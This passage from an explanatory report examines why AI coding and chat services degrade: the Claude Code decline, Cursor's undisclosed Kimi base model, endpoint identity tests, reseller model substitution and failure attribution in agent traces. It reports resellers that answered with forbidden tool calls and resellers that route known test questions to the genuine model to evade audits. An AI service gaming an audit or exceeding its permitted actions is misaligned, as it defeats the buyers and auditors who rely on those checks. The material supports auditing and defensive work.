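The evaluations were too noisy to settle the matter. On a hypothetical test of 500 programming tasks, of which the model passes about 70%, chance alone will typically make two runs of the same model differ by about three percentage points. A single comparison therefore can't reliably distinguish a real three-point drop from chance, and the company would need about 1,900 tasks per run to detect it clearly. Claude also often recovers from mistakes, so a session with many small errors can still end in a pass. An outside benchmark had the same weakness. According to *The Claude Code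 Nerf* (2026), a daily tracker of Claude Code's performance was still reporting normal results in early April.

Other outside figures were no better. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites the security firm Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks done by Opus 4.7, against 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. This is evidence that Claude is weak at secure coding, but not that it declined in March. The head of another security firm, TrustedSec, reported a 47% fall in code quality by his team's own measure. Both figures circulated during the same weeks, and readers could have used either to support what they already believed.

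In 2026 many Anthropic employees were using different builds of Claude Code from the public. An internal experiment with message queuing on the servers made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. The bug had already passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. It arose from the interaction between Claude Code, the API and the reasoning feature, so even someone at Anthropic who checked only one of these would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the code from all the relevant repositories, and Opus 4.7 then found the bug, though Opus 4.6 did not.

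Privacy rules added to the delay in 2025. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback, so the engineers often could not read the bad answers they were trying to explain. Users have good reason to want these limits, since their conversations include private matters and their employers' code. Some business customers also have contracts that govern what the provider may keep.

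User feedback is a way around the limits, because a user who submits a conversation consents to having somebody read it. In April 2026 a user on the forum Hacker News supplied the identifiers of five such sessions, and Cherny, who posts there as bcherny, read all five. The sessions had run at high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. They also gave him a lead that weeks of evaluations had not. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as the version number of a payment service's API, and had been right on the turns with deep reasoning.

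Anthropic also had more data than those rules might suggest. In a study of who uses Claude Code, it analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 with a method designed to protect privacy. A similar analysis could probably have counted how often Claude edited a file without first reading it, month by month, without an engineer opening any conversations, but a user did the counting instead.

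### The audit from a customer's own files

Claude Code saves a transcript of every session on the user's own computer, including the prompts, the replies and each tool call. *The Claude Code Nerf* attributes this to an early decision to make debugging easier, and notes that ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor keep such records on their own servers. On 2 April, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed a public complaint based on 6,852 of these transcripts on Claude Code's GitHub page.

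The full analysis is in benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Ben Vanik, who worked with Laurenzo, built the tools for it and had Claude write the text. The files it analyzes run from 30 January to 1 April 2026 and contain 234,760 tool calls. One measure is the number of files Claude read per edit, since a careful programmer looks at the surrounding code before changing anything.

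| Period | Files read per edit | Edits without reading the file first | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The analysis also covered the length of Claude's reasoning. This was harder to measure because Anthropic gradually stopped including the reasoning text in the local files between 5 and 12 March, and 60% of the reasoning blocks in the audit have no text. Each block still carries a string of characters called a signature, and in the 7,146 blocks that had both, the length of the signature closely tracked the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.97). From the signatures, the audit estimates that the typical length of the reasoning fell by about two-thirds between early and late February, before Anthropic began leaving out the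 text.

These files come from one small team with demanding work, and the team was changing how it worked. In February it ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March more than five or ten, across ten projects. The percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the good period, before 13 February, against nearly 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. Within the good period, the number of files read per edit dropped from 21.8 in one week to 6.3 in the next, so the measure was unstable before anybody complained. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, so the baseline may partly describe an older model. Claude's text also contains slips, such as naming 5 p.m. as the worst hour for thinking when its own table has lower figures for 7 p.m. and 9 p.m.

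Still, this was much better evidence than screenshots, because the shift was large, it appeared in several measures at once, and other users could repeat the method on their own files.

### How far the audit and the official account agree

The dates do not support InfoQ's judgement that the symptoms in the audit aligned closely with Anthropic's three causes. The decline started in mid-February, before any of the three began. The audited files end on 1 April, two weeks before the length limit was introduced. The deletion bug began on 26 March, so it could explain at most the final week, and it may not have affected most command-line sessions. The lower default effort began on 4 March and fits the worsening after that, but *The Claude Code Nerf* recounts Laurenzo's reply on GitHub that her team had been running at maximum effort for some time and that it did not help.

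Adaptive thinking is a better candidate for the cause of the February decline. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Anthropic introduced the feature with Opus 4.6 on 9 February. It lets the model decide how much to think on each turn. Cherny's reading of the five transcripts also pointed to adaptive thinking. He said he was investigating it with the model team and suggested turning it off in the meantime. One user in the thread reported a huge improvement from doing so, but another still got poor results. Anthropic's April report does not mention adaptive thinking, so the official account is probably incomplete. The company may have investigated the feature and cleared it, or fixed it separately, but it did not say so in the report, which customers treat as the full explanation.

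Anthropic's replies during the episode did not help. It closed Laurenzo's complaint within about a day of the first press coverage. On 16 April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that the company answered questions by pointing to a 6 March post in which Cherny told users they could change the effort setting themselves. By then Anthropic had already restored the old default and fixed the deletion bug. Rajesh Jethwa, a software executive quoted in LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), argued that during an incident developers most need to hear that somebody is investigating, even before anyone knows the cause.

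Many users suspected that Anthropic had cut Claude's thinking to save computing power. benvanik estimates that the team's usage in March would have cost $42,121 at Amazon's prices, against a subscription of $400. Nolan reports outages and usage caps in the same period, and a statement from Anthropic that demand had stretched its infrastructure. The company denied to Axios that the changes had anything to do with computing limits, and said in both postmortems that it does not intentionally degrade its models. But it also said that medium effort was attractive partly because it made users' allowances last longer, which means that each task used less computing power. Outsiders cannot establish the motive without seeing Anthropic's internal discussions, though the motive matters more than the faulty line of code to a customer deciding whether to ask for a refund.

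### Since April 2026

Anthropic promised to have more employees use the public build, run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changed Claude Code's system prompt, and introduce risky changes gradually. The same kind of bug has nevertheless come back. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates*, counted eight fixes in a single September release for faults that discarded cached input or reasoning.

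In November, Anthropic described a better way to separate software faults from the model's randomness. menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API* explains that, while replacing the software behind its API, Anthropic ran the model once and passed the recorded output through both the old and new code, so any difference had to come from the code. In April, about 98% of the ordinary software tests had passed, but only about a quarter of the real traffic compared this way matched. Engineers also found that converting the tests had weakened more than a hundred checks.

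Users are also pooling evidence. Researchers at the University of Washington run SyFI's *TraceLab*, a public collection of more than 665,000 steps taken by Claude and by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Unlike Laurenzo's files, such a collection could show whether a decline affects one team or everyone.

In September 2026 Anthropic made medium the default effort again, for Opus 5.5, and this time said so in its guide for developers. In Anthropic's tests, the new model at medium effort did as well as or better than Opus 5 at high effort on coding and office work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* points out that an application that never set an effort level now runs at medium on the new model without any change to its code. If the broadband company's integrator moves its assistant to Opus 5.5 without reading the guide, it will see the new model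 name in its trace but may not know that the effort level changed too.

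## Model identity: Cursor's Composer 2 and tests of which model an API serves

The model name in a trace may also not show who trained the model. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), credited the improvement to the company's "first continued pretraining run", meaning that Cursor had continued the main training of an existing model. The post did not name that model.

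### The name in the traffic

A developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays traffic between an application and the internet and displays it. One request contained the model identifier kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5, the previous model, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well, so the same method would probably have revealed nothing a few days later.

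The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's own employees with the discovery. If that is right, the base model's developers had to examine Cursor's product to recognise their work in it.

The companies' confirmation is better evidence than an identifier, which is only a label that somebody typed. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base", as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

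Fireworks AI hosted the finished model. During reinforcement learning, it also ran the copies of the model that attempted coding tasks, on several clusters of machines, while Cursor did the training. At least three companies therefore had a part in Composer 2, but the launch post named only one of them.

Later in March, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 and compared it with Composer 2. The report gives Kimi two scores on the public tests, one from running it in Cursor's software and one published by Moonshot.

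| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own tasks) | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (work in a command line) | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing bugs in public projects) | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Cursor's training clearly improved the model on two of the tests. On the third, Composer 2 scored less than a point above Moonshot's own figure, and Cursor describes the two models as similar. The launch post's table of scores listed only earlier Composer models, so a customer could not see how much of the performance came from the base model. Robinson's "quarter" does not show this either, because it measures how much of the computing each company did, not how much of the model's behaviour resulted from it.

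### Why a customer would want to know

Whatever safety tuning Moonshot gave Kimi K2.5 was in the weights that Cursor started from. Cursor then trained the model mostly on code and rewarded it for correct solutions, coding style and good communication. Besides its coding benchmark, Cursor lists evaluations of following instructions, handling interruptions and avoiding unrequested edits. None of these measures whether the original safety tuning survived.

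Further training can change behaviour it was not meant to change. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a small Llama model that received light extra training on code. After only 42 training steps, more than half the time a statistical test could detect a change in how the model continued Wikipedia passages. But traces of the base model can also persist. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied Hermes, a family of models made by applying one training recipe to three different bases. When choosing between equivalent tools, each model resembled its own base more than it resembled the other Hermes models. Cursor trained Composer 2 far more heavily than the models in either study, so these results can't be used to predict what happened to it. A customer who knows the base can look up its published weaknesses, but would need to test whether Composer 2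 still has them.

Some organisations also have rules about where their software comes from. VentureBeat noted that government and business customers increasingly ask about this, and that using a Chinese base model was sensitive for an American company. A rule against sending data to China might not affect Composer 2, since Cursor reached the model through Fireworks and not through Moonshot's servers. But a rule against Chinese-made models would apply wherever the servers were, and a customer with that rule could have broken it without knowing.

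Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 allows anyone to use the model commercially, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. Cursor, then valued at $29.3 billion, was very probably over the revenue limit, and VentureBeat suggested that it may not have been meeting the requirement at launch. Moonshot's statement that the use was authorised makes a breach less likely, because a separate agreement can replace the public terms. The agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did. The terms also change between versions. Willison pointed out in July 2026 that the Kimi K3 licence requires larger companies that sell models as a service to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use.

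Cursor has since been more open. *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush's announcement of the report on Cursor's site, named Kimi K2.5 as the base model and thanked the team behind it. When Composer 2.5 followed in May, Chowdhry (2026) could immediately report in *Cursor* that it used the same base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that customers still do not know what data Cursor added and that the company is training new models from scratch.

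### Testing an endpoint from its answers

Fynn depended on an oversight by Cursor. Outsiders can also use a method that needs only a model's answers, which no supplier can withhold from a paying customer. It suits a slightly different case, where a company sells access to a model under a well-known name and the buyer wants to check that the endpoint, the address that receives the buyer's requests, really serves that model.

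Because a model's answers vary at random, Gao and colleagues use a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source.

The auditor first chooses prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and told the model to continue each one. The auditor runs the published weights on a trusted machine and collects about ten answers per prompt, for a reference sample of 250. The auditor then sends the same prompts to the endpoint with the same settings and collects another 250.

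Next, the auditor measures how similar the answers are. The measure that worked best simply counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. From these counts the auditor computes a distance, known as the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the endpoint's sample − 2 × average similarity between the two samples

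If both samples come from the same model, an answer should be as similar to answers in the other sample as to those in its own, and the distance should be close to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average similarity is 0.30 within the reference sample, 0.34 within the endpoint's sample and 0.29 between the two. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.06.

To judge whether 0.06 is large, the auditor can mix all 500 answers together, split them at random into two new groups and recompute the distance, perhaps a thousand times. These groups differ only by chance. If only four of the thousand splits give a distance of 0.06 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the original result, and the auditor flags the endpoint.

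In trials with known alterations, such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks, the test typically detected the change 77% of the time with ten answers per prompt. It nearly always detected the replacement of one model with another, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters of replacements. It was weak at detecting a mild reduction in numerical precision.

Gao and colleagues applied the test in summer 2024 to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all selling Meta's Llama models. To be fair to the companies, the team flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a common 16-bit version. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity failed every test, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. Auditing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost at most a dollar. Those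 endpoints are long out of date, but much of the later work builds on the method.

One published example shows how ambiguous a failed test can be. The prompt was a fragment about a book of interviews with horror filmmakers. The reference model invented different details each time, while all three of Perplexity's answers began with the same city, publisher and year. A lower temperature could cause this repetition even with the right weights.

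The test also needs a trusted reference. Anyone with enough hardware can produce one for an open-weight model by running it, but for a closed model the only reference is the provider's official API. An auditor can therefore check a reseller against OpenAI's API, but can check that API only against its own earlier answers. A developer who had saved a few hundred of GPT-4o's answers in early April 2025 could have shown that the model's behaviour changed later that month.

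The test would have been little help with Composer 2. It would have shown a difference from Kimi K2.5, but Cursor's extra training would produce a difference even in a model built on Kimi. To suspect a common origin, an outsider would have had to compare Composer 2 with many models and notice that Kimi was unusually close.

### Resellers

The risk of substitution is greatest when the buyer goes through a reseller, a business that runs a gateway to the provider's models and often sells access at a discount or in countries the provider does not serve. Resellers have a reason to substitute because serving a cheaper model saves them a lot of money.

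Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that do not disclose where they send requests. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, so a paper may report results for GPT-5 that came from another model. They audited eight models at each of three services, sending set questions and using a fingerprinting tool to match the answers to a library of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

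In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which does not look like cheating to save money. A reseller may have redirected requests for convenience, or the tool may have made a mistake. In a trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. Even error rates that low matter if most sellers are honest. If 100 of 1,000 endpoints served a substitute, the tool would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 900, so more than a fifth of the flagged endpoints would be serving the advertised model.

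*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent audit and covers much newer models. The researchers tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Using an approach from *KBF* (2026), they asked factual questions that the genuine model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss, then compared the results with the official APIs. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price differed from the official service on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. This evidence is only suggestive, because a gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time even if price made no difference, and the researchers did not choose the resellers at random.

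Wu and colleagues retested 35 reseller-model pairs after 11 to 18 days, and seven of them gained or lost a flag. Six services were flagged both times. A buyer who tests once, before signing a contract, may therefore get a result that no longer holds two weeks later.

In the first round of tests, four resellers returned tool calls although the request had forbidden the model to use tools. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API counted for an identical request. At $5 per million input tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to every request. One reseller's account balance showed that it did charge for the extra tokens. They might come from a long hidden prompt or from false accounting, and the bill doesn't show which.

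### What a difference does not explain

A hidden system prompt can also make these tests wrongly flag an honest seller. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to models whose identity they knew, Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model in 67% of cases, and the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) did so in 53%. Wang and colleagues' own test uses a model's choice among equivalent tools, such as Gmail or Outlook for sending an email. System prompts change that choice less often, and the test was wrong in 7% of cases. The comparison covered only five models, all small enough to run locally, so the exact rates may not apply to the largest ones.

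Other legitimate choices have the same effect. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists the temperature, repetition penalties, default system prompts and serving software, which sellers usually do not document. Faults in the serving layer, like those that affected Claude in 2025, can also change the output. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asked models for random numbers, which each model produces with its own slight biases. They compared 15 pairs of providers selling the same model, and 14 pairs differed. They attributed the differences to compressed weights and low-level computing code, which can change the output without any substitution of the model.

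An endpoint can also pass an identity check and still perform badly. At all three resellers in the audit by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, the fingerprint of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% at each, against 84% through Google's official API. The researchers could not explain why three independently run services had nearly the same low accuracy.

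Sellers who do intend to cheat can make detection harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes sellers who recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model, and sellers who swap models on a random share of requests. Random swapping is easier to catch. In simulations, KBF detected 95% of cases in which as few as 15% of requests went to a substitute, but no test of this kind catches a seller who recognises the test questions.

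None of these results shows intent. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claims" when a fingerprint points to a model other than the one advertised, but they state that the term does not establish what the operator meant to do. The same mismatch could come from a configuration mistake, an undisclosed fallback for busy periods or a decision to defraud customers. The seller's routing records would distinguish these causes, but customers normally have no access to them.

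If the integrator behind the broadband company's assistant bought its model through a reseller, it could run these tests itself by sending prompts directly to the reseller's API. The broadband company could not run them reliably, because the integrator adds its system prompt and retrieved documents to everything the company types. A positive result would justify the integrator in asking the reseller for its routing records or buying elsewhere, but not in accusing it of fraud. Wu and colleagues recommend that applications enforce tool permissions in their own code, so that a forbidden tool call has no effect, whoever inserted it. This safeguard works even if the cause is never found.

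## Orchestration: how much a full record helps in finding the cause

A reseller's routing records would show which model answered a request. In many products, that does little to explain a wrong reply, because the request passes through several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. The orchestration software feeds one agent's answer to another, so the error may have started twenty steps earlier.

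The obvious remedy is to keep a complete record of each run. To test how much that helps, researchers have given a model the record of a failed run and asked it where the run went wrong, then repeated the test with parts of the record removed.

### What a trace contains

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a benchmark called TraceElephant. They ran three agent systems 380 times on public test tasks and kept the 220 runs that failed. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 85 of the failures. Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under one orchestrator, produced 91. The other 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. The researchers treated SWE-Agent's functions, such as planning and tool use, as its components.

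To record the runs without altering the systems, the team put a small program between each system and its language model. The program copied every request and response before passing it on. The traces contain three kinds of information. The outputs are what each agent wrote, plus the logs of any tools it called. The inputs are everything an agent received before it acted, such as instructions, messages from other agents and text that the software added. The metadata describes the whole run, including the task, the list of agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

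An earlier benchmark, Who&When, has much less complete records. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems, and their logs consist mainly of what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues describe the logs as containing only outputs, which is slightly unfair because Who&When includes the system prompts for its automatically generated teams. But it does not show the input each agent received at each step.

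### Which step counts as the cause

In each benchmark, the reader of a trace has to name both the component that caused the failure and the decisive step, the point where the run went wrong. The two benchmarks define that step differently.

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue from there would have led to success. If several mistakes qualify, they count the earliest one. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point at which the run could no longer succeed.

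Who&When: decisive step = earliest step whose correction turns the failure into a success

TraceElephant: decisive step = earliest step after which every possible continuation fails

Suppose the integrator divides the broadband assistant into four agents. A planner breaks up the request, a records agent looks up the fault, a calculator works out the credit, and a checker compares the result with the outage records. The customer had no connection for four days and is owed £24. The records agent misreads the entry and reports five days, so the calculator arrives at £30, and the checker approves that amount.

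Under the Who&When rule, the records agent caused the failure, because correcting its mistake would have produced £24. Under the TraceElephant rule, the checker caused it, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker failed to catch the misreading, which was its job. The TraceElephant rule attributes the failure to a later component if that component should have caught the earlier mistake.

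The TraceElephant rule is useful for deciding what to repair, but applying it requires knowing what each component was supposed to do. If the integrator had told the checker to look only at politeness, the decisive step would be the records agent's instead, and no one could tell from the checker's output alone which instruction it had been given. The rule also doesn't determine who should be held responsible for the mistake. An integrator that bought its checker from another firm could use the rule to blame that firm, even though the integrator's own records agent misread the entry.

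Finding the decisive step is hard even for people. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the Who&When failures. The experts spent about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15–30% of the labels. Chen and colleagues measured how well their annotators agreed before discussing the cases. Agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

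### Removing parts of the record

Chen and colleagues then had GPT-4o read the traces. In their main method, the model worked as an agent that could list all the outputs, open the input and output of any step, and submit an answer. It also received the correct answer to the original task or, for the software repairs, the test results.

| What GPT-4o could read | Named the right component | Named the right step |
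|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| No inputs or metadata | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports these results as relative improvements of 22% for the component (from 54% to 66%) and 76% for the step (from 17% to 30%). In percentage points, the gains are 12 and 13. Out of 220 failed runs, GPT-4o found the decisive step in about 67 with the full record and about 37 with outputs alone.

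Missing inputs therefore make the cause much harder to find. In the refund example, if the calculator writes "£30", we need to see its input to tell whether it multiplied wrongly or received the wrong number of days. The Stanford researchers had the same difficulty with legal research tools when they could not see the passages the model had received.

Even with the full record, GPT-4o missed about 150 of the 220 decisive steps. It still did better than chance. *ReCast* (2026) reports that runs of the two multi-agent systems have an average of 25 candidate steps, so a random pick would be right about once in 25. But an integrator that kept everything and used this method would usually have looked for the fault at the wrong step.

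Some mistakes leave no sign until much later. In Magentic-One, most decisive steps came early, when the orchestrator planned and assigned the work. GPT-4o found only 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run, against 52% of those in the last third. A bad plan looks reasonable until an agent tries to carry it out, whereas a tool that crashes near the end leaves an error message beside the failure.

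Chen and colleagues also had the model test its diagnoses. It proposed up to three candidate steps, reran the system up to each one, changed that step's input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and checked whether the agent's behaviour improved over the next three steps. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30% to 33%, and the faulty component from 66% to 67%. The researchers stopped after three steps because many of the failures came from flaws in the system's design, so one correction might not have made the whole run succeed. Only somebody who can run the entire system can use this method, which normally means the integrator.

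Without the correct answer to the task, accuracy fell to 59% for the component and 26% for the step. A live service has no answer key, although the broadband company could work out one customer's refund by hand after a complaint.

### Newer models and a disputed label

GPT-4o is now old, and newer models are much better at reading traces. Zhang and colleagues' best results on Who&When in 2025 were 53.5% for the component and 14.2% for the step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of logs to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models found 43–52% of the decisive steps in the short runs, which average 9 steps, and 25–39% in the long runs, which average 29. Judging by the percentages, the test apparently had only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the best and worst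 models differed by four runs on the long ones.

The newest models, reading mostly outputs, therefore do at least as well as GPT-4o did with the full record, although on different runs. Zheng and colleagues did not vary the record, so their results can't show how much a current model would gain from the inputs. Better reading probably can't find every cause, however. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 Who&When failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them, about 39 cases, a developer cannot reliably identify the cause from the outputs. A stronger model may guess correctly in some of those cases, but the outputs lack the evidence to justify the guess.

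How a model reads the log also affects how often it finds the cause. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude Opus 5 found 46.4% of the decisive steps in short runs when it read the raw log, and 55.2% when it could navigate a map of which steps had influenced which others.

A model may also compute relevant information that doesn't show up in its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open-weight models, which are the numbers a model computes while it reads. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier picked out the decisive step in 48% of the short runs, while the model itself named it in at most 14%. Only a party with the weights can read a model's activations, so an integrator that rents its model through an API cannot use this technique.

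*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes the scoring. Three experienced AI engineers independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept that it began by writing code. The paper concludes that the models are capable enough and that their poor results come from benchmarks that accept only one right answer.

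Their evidence supports only part of that conclusion. A benchmark with one label per run will mark some sensible answers as wrong, but planting the fault removes the disagreement over labels. *VERSE* (2026) did so in 1,354 traces, each with one known fault, and its model still named the exact step only 36.9% of the time and came within one step 57.3% of the time. It identified the right type of fault in 62% of the traces. The model did worse on 208 natural failures that people had labelled, where its first choice was a step they had flagged 22.6% of the time.

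An integrator can use a tool like this to decide where to look first, and then run a test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends repeating the run with one thing changed, such as the agent or the environment, to see whether that affects the failure. The fault may lie in a broken test or a missing permission rather than in any agent. If the evidence fits several causes equally well, the book recommends recording the verdict as "unresolved". That is uncomfortable for a supplier to tell a customer, but a confident wrong answer would lead to repairs on the wrong component.

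### From missing fields to separate companies

Chen and colleagues removed fields from files that one team held in full. They did not study companies that withhold records from each other. Applying their results to a supply chain is an inference, though a reasonable one, because company boundaries tend to hide the same fields. In a common arrangement, with a hosted model and an integrator that keeps traces, the parties would hold roughly the following:

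| Part of the trace | Model provider | Integrator | Deploying organisation | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Within the requests it receives | Yes | Usually, in the transcript | Own messages |
| Agents' prompts and tool descriptions | Those sent with each request | Yes | Rarely | No |
| System design and code | No | Yes | No | No |
| Input to each step | For calls to its own model, if it keeps them | Yes | No | No |
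| Output of each step | For calls to its own model, if it keeps them | Yes | Final reply | Final reply |
| Tool logs | Only results passed back to the model | Yes | Queries to its own databases | No |

Only the integrator sees something close to the full record. The broadband company and its customer see the final reply and perhaps a few earlier messages, which is much less than even the poorest record in the experiment, since that still contained what every agent wrote. The provider may have detailed inputs and outputs for its own model, but if the integrator sends the checker's work to another company's model, each provider has only part of the run and neither can see how the parts fit together.

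The percentages do not apply to agents split between companies, because the experiment removed one kind of field from every step, while a company boundary usually hides everything about certain steps. If the records agent belongs to a contractor, the integrator may have complete inputs for its own three agents but only the fourth's answer. A company can also ask its supplier for the missing information, which GPT-4o could not do.

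*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) supports the inference. It distinguishes the question of which agent caused an outcome from the question of who authorised that agent to act, and argues that both are manageable when one organisation governs all the agents and sets up the right records. Even then, the evidence is spread across the agents' separate contexts. When the agents belong to different organisations, each organisation must also be persuaded to hand over its share of the evidence.

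Handing over a full trace can also expose confidential information. Chen and colleagues could publish their traces because the tasks came from public tests, and they still filtered out file paths and possible personal details. The broadband assistant's traces would contain customers' messages, line records and the integrator's prompts.

### Gateways and silent failures

TraceElephant's recording program sat between the system and its model, as a gateway does. A gateway receives every request in full, so it is a good place to keep a trace, but it can also change the input before passing it on. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues faults that arise there and sorts them by whether ordinary monitoring would detect them.

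A loud failure produces an error code, a crash or a timeout, and somebody gets an alert. In a retry storm, for example, a provider briefly fails and a hundred agents all retry at the same intervals, so each wave of requests exceeds the provider's limit. A silent failure returns the code 200, which means success. In one bug from the public records of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, the software gave every tool call in a reply the number zero, so the application joined the arguments of separate calls into one unreadable string. The error appeared only on the next turn, and it looked like a network problem.

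The other silent failure in the catalogue is the loss of part of a conversation. Suppose the broadband company's gateway stores each conversation's history and adds it to every request. The customer sends two messages in quick succession. The first gives the dates of the fault, and the second asks for the refund to go to her bank card because she is about to close her account.

1. The gateway reads the stored history, adds the first message and calls the model.
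2. Half a second later it reads the stored history again. The first message is not there yet, because the gateway saves only after the model replies. It adds the second message and calls the model.
3. The reply to the second message arrives first, and the gateway saves a history that ends with the bank card request.
4. The reply to the first message arrives, and the gateway saves its own copy over the other one. The bank card request is gone.

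She asks when she will get the money, and the assistant tells her the credit will appear on next month's bill. Her screen still shows her earlier request and the assistant's reply, so she concludes that the assistant is careless. The provider received a well-formed conversation and answered it sensibly. The gateway's monitoring shows successful requests at normal speed. To find the fault, somebody has to compare the input of the last request to the model with the transcript on her screen, and an integrator that logs only outputs cannot do that.

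Pandey and Singh found this fault in their own test software, not a live service. Nearly all conversations survived a switch from one provider to another intact when 5 were running at once, but only about 28% did when 100 were. Because the conversations shared one store, the backup model also received fragments of other people's conversations, which would be a privacy breach in a real product. The researchers noticed only because they were already measuring whether the model kept track of a conversation. They fixed the fault by giving each conversation its own copy of the history. A gateway that stores no histories and only forwards what the application sends would avoid this fault.

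Pandey and Singh conclude that the most serious gateway failures are silent, but their catalogue has only five entries, and only two of those are silent. Three come from one product's bug reports, and the other two come from the researchers' own tests, which they designed to stress stored conversations and retries. Both researchers work for a company called Metriqual. They do not say in the paper what it sells, but a firm in this field could profit from demand for the new monitoring tools they call for. The mechanism is still convincing because programmers have long known about this kind of overwriting error and can reproduce it with the published script. How often this error happens in commercial gateways is unknown, and bug reports will understate it if Pandey and Singh are right about silent failures.

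They also looked for documented cases in which the model itself had got worse, but found none with a known mechanism and a source that others could check. Users often complain that a model has got worse, but the cause can lie outside the model, as it did both times Claude's performance declined.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

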